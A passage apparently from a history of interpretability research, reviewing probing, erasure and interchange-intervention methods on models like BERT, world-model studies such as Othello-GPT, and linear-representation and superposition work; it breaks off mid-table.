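Probes became especially popular for studying language models. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) examined two of these models, ELMo and BERT, which had been trained on large amounts of English text without grammatical labels. Both models produce an activation vector for each word in a sentence, based on the word and those around it.

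Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree, in which links connect each word to the words that depend on it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link from "was", because the chef was out of food. "Store" is four links away, although it comes right before "was". A model that tracked only which words are close together in the text would wrongly treat "store" as more closely linked to "was" than "chef" is.

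Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear transformation B that makes the distances between word vectors match the distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

B is a table of weights that turns each vector into a new one, perhaps with fewer entries. They fitted a single B to thousands of sentences that people had analysed. Squared distances suit trees well. In "boys chase dogs", each noun is one link from the verb and two from the other noun. If B puts "chase" at (0, 0), "boys" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, the same as the numbers of links.

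For a new sentence, they calculated the distance between every pair of words, joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of its links were correct.

| Source of the word vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, which ignore context | 26.8% |
| The same, after a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
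| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% |

A second probe, which estimated each word's distance from the top of the tree, identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences using the best BERT layer, compared with 64.4% using random weights. The information was also compact, since giving the transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 entries didn't improve the trees, although the original vectors had up to 1,024.

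The untrained layer is the most informative baseline because it can mix information from different words, just as ELMo's first layer does. It beat the chain of neighbouring words, mostly through small departures from that chain. Training therefore accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points, which is still a large effect and hard to explain by counting neighbouring words.

But the distances between words in a syntax tree leave out part of the grammar. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the squared distances were not designed to capture the existence, type and direction of syntactic links all at once. "Boys chase dogs" and "dogs chase boys" have the same distances between the same words, so a perfect score on this test would not show that a model represents who is chasing whom.

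### Does the probe do the work?

If a layer preserves all the information in a sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training can learn any task from it, including ones the network never learned. Hewitt and Manning defended their probe by arguing that it was too simple to learn to parse sentences by itself. For example, it did badly on ELMo's input vectors, which contain a lot of information about individual words.

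Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check, much like the random groupings that Bullinaria had recommended. Suppose a probe has to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same 45 and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "ran" might always be tag 12. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity.

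These are their results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was hardly better than the linear one at parts of speech but far better at memorising random labels. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also change which one looked best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has a small advantage in accuracy because it makes individual words easier to identify.

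Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. Some researchers also had good reason to use larger probes, since a network might store useful properties in a form that no linear probe can read. *Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore argues for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either measure is easy to game on its own.

Even an ideal probe shows only what a layer encodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether this is a good guide to what the network needs for its task. Their networks took two sentences and classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task, and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

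They then probed networks trained on ordinary sentences and networks trained only on past-tense sentences for the tense of the main verb. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one design, the probe was right 82.9% of the time for the first kind of network and 82.8% for the second. The probe was tested on verbs it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't have simply memorised which verbs were past.

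Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full data set, starting with random word vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The probe still detected tense better than chance, and about equally well whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

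In a last test, Ravichander and colleagues used networks trained to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect whether a string contained a c well above chance, although this was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden layers encoded it less well. A network with spare capacity may retain information it does not use, so a positive result from a probe is very weak evidence that the network uses the information.

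A negative result can be more informative, but its meaning also depends on the probe. No linear probe can decode "exactly one is on" from the layer that copies a and b, although later layers can still compute it from that layer.

### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, removing information about that property should make the network perform worse. Zhou and colleagues had removed single units from vision networks, but information about grammar is usually spread over many units. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed directions in the network's representation space rather than single units.

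They trained a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech, and removed each activation vector's component along the direction the probe had found. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the vector (2, 1) has position 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along it. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose position along the direction is 0. A new probe could still find the property along another direction, so they kept training probes and removing the directions they found until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer, which predicts words.

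Removing any directions can do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
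| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing information about broad parts of speech did much more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses that information. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct part of speech back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully, so the removal hadn't destroyed much else that mattered.

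A probe could easily read the start of a phrase from the vectors, but removing that information did the model no harm. The model may have used it in an earlier layer and no longer needed it. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it mattered, but with so few properties they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

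They concluded that BERT also needs the type of grammatical link, but their evidence for this is weak. The vectors in this version of BERT have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. The input in these tests also included the word BERT was predicting. When they hid that word, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57% to 4.7% whether they removed the grammatical directions or random ones. By their own standard, this result is not evidence that BERT uses the type of grammatical link. Parts of speech still mattered in this harder test.

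### Swapping states between inputs

Erasure can show that a network depends on some information, but not how the network uses it. Erasure can also leave a layer in a state that no real input would produce. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a more specific test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. This test, called an interchange intervention, replaces part of the network's state for one input with the corresponding part of its state for another.

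Researchers begin with a hypothesis about the steps the network goes through. For example, a network that adds three digits x, y and z might first compute x + y, store the result somewhere in a hidden layer, and then add z. The researchers propose a place where the network perhaps stores x + y, run the network on one input, and save the state of that place. They then run the network on another input, replace the state of that place with the saved one, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

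Suppose two very small networks each have two hidden units and an output that adds them, and someone proposes that the first unit in each stores x + y. A researcher can test this by running each network on the input (1, 2, 3) while replacing the first unit's value with the one it takes on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 4 + 5 from the second input to 3 from the first and give 12.

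| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the hidden units compute | x + y and z | x and y + z |
| Hidden state and output for (1, 2, 3) | (3, 3), output 6 | (1, 5), output 6 |
| Hidden state and output for (4, 5, 6) | (9, 6), output 15 | (4, 11), output 15 |
| Hidden state after the swap | (9, 3) | (4, 5) |
| Predicted output | 12 | 12 |
| Observed output | 12 | 9 |

The two networks give the same answer to every ordinary question, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them. The swap confirms the hypothesis for Network 1 and refutes it for Network 2.

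One swap is not enough. Swapping the *second* unit of Network 2 also gives 12, because each digit in the second input happens to be 3 larger than the matching digit in the first. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the prediction is still 12, but swapping the second unit gives 15. A complete test would cover all one million pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs.

This is a much stricter standard than a probe has to meet. It also shows why Ramsey is wrong to claim that interpreting a network's states adds nothing to an explanation, because someone who knows that the first unit of Network 1 stands for x + y can predict the 12 without knowing any of the weights.

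Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to BERT. The task was to identify the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The program they had used to write the sentences works out the answer step by step, comparing the matching phrases and then combining the results. Those steps already gave them a hypothesis about what a network might do. After training on the task, BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, while a simpler network without BERT's earlier training on ordinary text got 46.3%.

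Geiger and colleagues swapped internal states in both networks and concluded that BERT partly followed the program's steps and that the simpler network did not. The contrast isn't very surprising, since the simpler network couldn't do the task. The finding about BERT matters more, because a model could in principle have done well without following any of those steps.

### Harding's conditions

Harding set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property:

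1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could represent the property wrongly.

These conditions combine the three senses of representation from the start of this history with the philosophers' requirement that a representation can be mistaken. Probes with good controls are evidence for the first condition, and erasure is evidence for the second. A swap can test the third, because it puts a state into the network that is wrong for the current input. When Network 1 receives (1, 2, 3) but its first unit is set to 9, that unit misrepresents 1 + 2, and the later calculation goes wrong as if the first two digits added up to 9.

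*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a network that must compare the items in each of two pairs, then compare the results. If one pair consists of faces, an internal state might track whether they show the same expression. The state carries this information, and the right answer depends on it. If the state takes the value for "same" when the expressions differ, the network may give the wrong label, and the misrepresentation helps explain the error.

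Yetman accepts nearly the same condition about information as Harding and requires something close to use, but rejects Harding's third condition, that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of misrepresentation. For example, if Network 1 overestimated x + y by 2 and underestimated z by 2, both representations would be incorrect, but the network would still get the sum right.

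This seems to show only that misrepresentation doesn't always cause failure, so the condition could still be useful. In the example with two mistakes, explaining the correct answer still requires knowing about both. The practical difference between Harding and Yetman may be small, since a state that meets the use condition under many different swaps has usually had many chances to misrepresent. They disagree more about tasks. Harding's conditions concern what a state represents when the system performs a particular task, while Yetman thinks a general account of representation shouldn't depend on the task.

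### When too many explanations fit

The swaps in the adding networks were simple because each number had its own unit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to states that are spread over many units. To swap such a state, researchers first convert the activation vector into new coordinates, one of which represents the proposed step. They then replace that coordinate with the value it has for another input and convert the result back into an activation vector.

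Everything then depends on which translations count. Take again a layer that copies two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, in a network whose later layers correctly report whether exactly one is on. The copying layer has not worked out the answer. But someone could use this table to translate its states:

| Hidden state (a, b) | Exactly one on? | Leftover |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | 1 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 1 |
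| (1, 0) | yes | 2 |
| (1, 1) | no | 2 |

Swapping "yes" from the input (1, 0) into the input (0, 0) means keeping the leftover 1 and looking up "yes, 1" in the table, which gives the state (0, 1). The network's output then indicates that exactly one input is on, as predicted. Every other swap also works, so the layer passes the interchange test perfectly even though the table, rather than the layer, carries out the step being tested.

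Such a table only requires different inputs to produce different hidden states, and random weights will often do that. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem is general, because researchers who allow any mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm. People had turned to interventions partly because a powerful probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, and a mapping can do the same.

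If only simple mappings were allowed, such as linear ones, the copying layer would fail the test and the earlier version with a third hidden unit would pass. This restriction makes sense if the next layer reads information in roughly the same way. But it assumes that networks store information in a simple form, and a network that used a step but stored it in a curved or otherwise complicated form would fail.

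Another reply is to fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others. A lookup table would fail this test because it has no entries for states that weren't in the fitting data. However, a flexible mapping might learn the underlying rule, just as a large probe can learn a task, and so succeed on new inputs too. The safest approach is to use both restrictions and also try the same mapping on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success isn't evidence that training produced the proposed steps.

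Even with these precautions, more than one explanation may fit the same network, a problem that Maxime Méloux and colleagues raised in 2025. Suppose a network's hidden layer copies the digits x, y and z, and its output unit adds them all at once. The hidden state can be rewritten as x + y, x − y and z. If the value of x + y for (1, 2, 3) is replaced with its value for (4, 5, 6), the new state is (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, which fits the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first. But the state can also be rewritten as y + z, y − z and x, and then every swap fits the hypothesis that the network adds y and z first. Both translations are linear and work for all numbers, so neither precaution helps to choose between them.

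In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop assuming each network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes.

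That is convincing when one explanation fits inside the other, as an account of cells fits inside an account of organs. It is less convincing for the adding network, where the two hypotheses differ on what happens first. Each correctly predicts the results of its own swaps, so someone who only wants to control the output can use either. But as claims about the order in which the network adds the digits, both are false, because it adds all three in a single step.

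## World models or surface statistics in language models, 2020 to 2026

Interventions can show that a language model uses an internal state, but not whether that state is about anything beyond the text. Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, mainly what a speaker intends to communicate. In their account, understanding someone means working out the intent from the expression. The training text contains plenty of expressions but none of the intents, so they conclude that no amount of it would be enough to learn how the two are related.

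Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said this about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when the researchers gave it a similar problem.

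Later models give much better advice about bears. It is unclear how much this counts against Bender and Koller's argument, because many of these models also learn from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller allow that such data could teach a system some meaning. They also argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, could not learn to run programs if it never observed what a program does when it runs. But the code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and they accept that a learner able to recognise these tests would have partial access to meaning. This concession could apply quite widely, since ordinary text also reports what people did after someone told them something.

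Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that the octopus story assumes that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass and still be a stamp, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the concept of a stamp gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. If so, one can't tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings, and has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. A model might learn the relations between concepts from text because human concepts produced the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from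 the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

The weakness of this reply is that relations alone may fit many different things, as Newman pointed out to Russell. But Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they agree that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. So the two sides agree about what the octopus can't do, and some of their disagreement is over whether to call what it does learn "meaning".

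*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Nobody alive has met the mathematician Peano, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community with a history of using his name. A language model trained on that community's writing may refer to him in the same way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) connects this reply with semantic externalism, which has dominated the philosophy of language since the 1980s. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, researchers can't discover what a model's words refer to just by looking inside it. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

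Experiments can test whether a network trained only on sequences can reconstruct the hidden process that generated them, though they can't decide how to use the word "meaning".

### A board that the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript of the game lists the squares played but not the colours of the discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network of the same type as GPT-2 to predict the next move from such transcripts. An arbitrary word represented each of the 60 playable squares, so nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board.

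After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible first moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was still 0.02%, so it could not have memorised the games.

They then trained probes to read from the network whether each square was black, white or empty. In the seventh layer, the probes made these errors:

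| Network's training | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Random legal games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The probe with a hidden layer did badly on the untrained network, so it can't have computed the board by itself from just any record of the moves.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activation vectors in the middle of a game. They shifted a vector in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour, then did the same in every later layer. Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black may play in the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, a network that uses the board should stop predicting that move unless another line makes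 it legal.

They tested this on 1,000 positions, comparing the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the edit, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68 errors. Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game can reach, and the averages for those were 0.06 errors after the edit and 2.59 before.

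These edits are much better evidence than the probes. A network could record the board as a by-product and still choose its moves from a long list of correlations between earlier and later moves. But an edit leaves the transcript unchanged, so a network that relied only on those correlations should not change its predictions to match the edited board. No legal game leads to the unreachable boards, so no transcript's statistics could give the right predictions for them.

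Because linear probes failed, Li and colleagues thought the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. On the same network, linear probes were right about 75% of the time when they classified squares as black, white or empty, and 99.6% of the time when the labels were "mine" (the current player's colour), "yours" or empty.

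Translating between the two descriptions requires knowing whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This has the same form as the exclusive-or problem, which no linear readout can solve. The relative description also suits the task, because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding a fixed direction to the activation vector in each layer. They averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Because the edit is so simple, the editing method is less likely to be responsible for the result.

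The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, researchers can often read the correct moves from an earlier layer than the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. But edits to this representation still worked late in the game, so the network probably combines several methods. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and had very similar features.

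So a network can recover something from sequences that never mention it. This only partly answers Bender and Koller, because an Othello transcript completely determines the board, while a newspaper leaves most of the world undetermined. The network also couldn't pick out a disc on a real board, just as the octopus in their argument couldn't pick out a coconut.

### Three claims behind "world model"

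When people say that such a network has a world model, they can mean at least three things. They may mean that the current state of the world can be decoded from the network's activation vector. They may mean that the network treats the world coherently, so that it handles two histories the same way if they lead to the same situation and differently if they don't. Or they may mean that the network relies on its picture of the world when it learns a new task.

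The Othello probes tested only whether the board state could be decoded from the network's activations. Editing those activations showed that the network uses the board state to predict moves. But a network could do this and still be incoherent in some situations, or be unable to use the board state for anything else.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation vectors. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been fitted on. For places in New York City, most of them fairly obscure, it accounted for only 36%. Probes could also predict the years in which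 historical figures died and the release dates of songs, films and books.

A probe could do well even if the model had no map and recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.07 when the probe had been fitted on other places in the same country, and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but the wrong spot. They considered this weak evidence that the model stores relative positions, since it might instead store membership in regions that cross national borders.

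They also found single units that tracked place or time. They took one that tracked release dates, fixed its value by hand, and asked the model to complete sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19...". Changing the unit's value could change the predicted decade for all three works. This is some evidence that the model uses this information, but only for dates and a few examples.

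One objection is that word counts already contain a lot of geography, because cities that are close together tend to appear in the same sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier researchers, including Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan in 2009, who approximately recovered the relative positions of cities with simple techniques of this kind. Louwerse and Nick Benesh also found the layout of Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that these studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That is true, but a large model might do better just because it has learned from more text. Running the same probes on word counts from the same text could test this.

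The objection shows that a decodable map is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated than counting names. The map may still be in the model, and if Huh and colleagues are right, counting names is itself a way of learning about the world. But because the method also works for Middle-earth, finding a map in a model can't by itself show that the model's states refer to real places.

### The streets of Manhattan

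Predicting legal moves is a poor test of coherence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the board, but its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full.

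To test coherence directly, they trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random ones. When tested on new pairs of points, the networks gave valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

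Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. For routes that led to different situations, they took the shortest continuations that are legal after one route but not the other, and measured how many of them the network also allowed after only that route. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every step a probability above 1%.

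| Trained on | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same situation treated alike | Different situations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The intersection could be decoded from both trained networks, yet neither was coherent. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the second network's routes. Some streets on it were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors in the routes didn't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

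An incoherent map can make a network fragile, but it doesn't always. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 8%. The network trained on random routes, the one with the impossible map, still produced only valid routes. Even when they replaced half its turns, 97% were valid. Perhaps many of its inconsistencies involve unlikely turns, which show up when one samples thousands of routes but matter less when one always follows the turn the network rates most likely.

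The Othello network trained on random games did well on the same tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as anyone changed its moves. The older tests had hardly distinguished the two. In both Othello and Manhattan, random data led to more coherent networks, probably because it covers situations that sensible players and drivers avoid. People don't write at random either, so ordinary text may also leave some situations out.

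Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both in only 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models did so in 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the much more capable models of 2026. However, GPT-4 solved the puzzles without being coherent, so better answers from newer models wouldn't show that those models are coherent.

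### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as the ellipses in which they move. Isaac Newton later explained these patterns with laws that also apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

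They then trained the network a little further on a new task, which was to give the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When Vafa and colleagues gave the network the correct force for 1% of the observations in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a search program to find the formula that best described its answers. On five different samples the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to the correct law every time.

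The comparison seems a little unfair, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, which appears in Newton's formula but which the positions reveal little about. A heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to move, so its mass hardly affects its orbit. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance. The five formulas also don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, since the search program would return arbitrary formulas even if the network's answers followed no simple law.

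The network may have failed because forces weren't necessary for predicting the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's geometry was enough. Similarly, Hinton's family-tree network had no unit for a person's own sex, which wasn't needed to answer its questions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, says the reason for the failure is still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention a different kind of network that in 2023 did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

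They ran a similar test with Othello. They trained networks on random games, then gave them small new tasks in which every board position had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board would give the same answer for any two games that reached the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the network with GPT's design scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A network that learned the new tasks from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello first hadn't helped. With four other designs, learning Othello first improved the first score but lowered the second.

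The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, its output often had some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. The network had apparently retained little about the board beyond what the original task required.

This is consistent with the finding that a linear probe can read 99.6% of squares correctly. Even at that accuracy, the probe would get at least one square wrong in nearly a quarter of positions if its errors on different squares were independent. A probe trained on millions of labelled boards can also find information that a network doesn't use when it learns something else from a few examples.

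The networks trained on orbits and Othello each learned from a single kind of sequence. Large language models learn from text about almost everything, so storing facts in a form that suits many tasks is more useful for them. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which such models inferred facts scattered across their training data and applied them to other tasks. This is evidence that the models can use facts in new tasks, but a model could do this with many facts and still be as inconsistent as GPT-4 was about three people in a row of seats.

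## Splitting activations into features, 2013 to 2026

Nanda and colleagues changed the board position represented inside the Othello network by adding a fixed direction to its activation vectors. Ten years earlier, language researchers had found that adding and subtracting word vectors gave sensible results. The best-known example is king − man + woman, which gives a vector closer to "queen" than to any other word.

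Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested how general such regularities were. They gave each word a list of several hundred numbers and adjusted the numbers until each word's list helped to predict the words up to ten places before or after it. They wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as which city is to Germany as Paris is to France, and 10,675 about grammar, such as which word is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big". To answer the question about "small", they calculated biggest − big + small from the words' lists and looked for the word with the nearest list. They counted only the exact word as correct. Their best method for meaning, which had no nonlinear hidden layer, got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions right. A recurrent network, the type Elman had used, got 9% and 36% when trained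 on the same text.

Excluding the words in the question from the search made the test a little easier. If "man" and "woman" have similar vectors, then king − man + woman can't be far from "king", which might otherwise have ranked above "queen". Still, the difference between two words' vectors often carried over to other pairs. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that Madrid − Spain + France is closest to "Paris", although the network was trained without any labels for capitals. Thornton's objection applies here too, since the network learned only which words occur near each other.

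### The linear representation hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, examined the idea behind these results, that models represent high-level concepts as directions. They pointed out that people had meant at least three things by this. The first is that the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". The second is that a linear probe can read a concept, such as whether a text is in English or French. The third is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept, so that a model about to say "king" says "queen" instead. Park and colleagues defined the first idea precisely, proved that it is connected to the other two, and found examples in Llama-2.

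Park and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a right angle. A language model's probability for the next word depends on the product λ·γ, where λ is a vector for the text so far and γ is a vector for the candidate word. Suppose someone doubles the first entry of every λ and halves the first entry of every γ. All the products stay the same, so the model behaves as before. But among the λ vectors, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Park and colleagues therefore chose a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same.

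Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and tested it on more than 900 related concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and shapes Park et al. found appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. This is a serious problem for evidence based on angles, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. It is a less serious problem for the evidence from probes and from adding vectors.

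### More features than units

A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a language model probably needs to keep track of far more than n properties of its input. To study how a network could store the extra ones, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to represent features with fewer hidden units than features and then recover them. When five features were usually active, a network with two hidden units stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, along directions that were not all at right angles.

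Three features and two units are enough to show why this works. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later unit reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

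| Active features | Hidden state | Totals for features 1, 2, 3 | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
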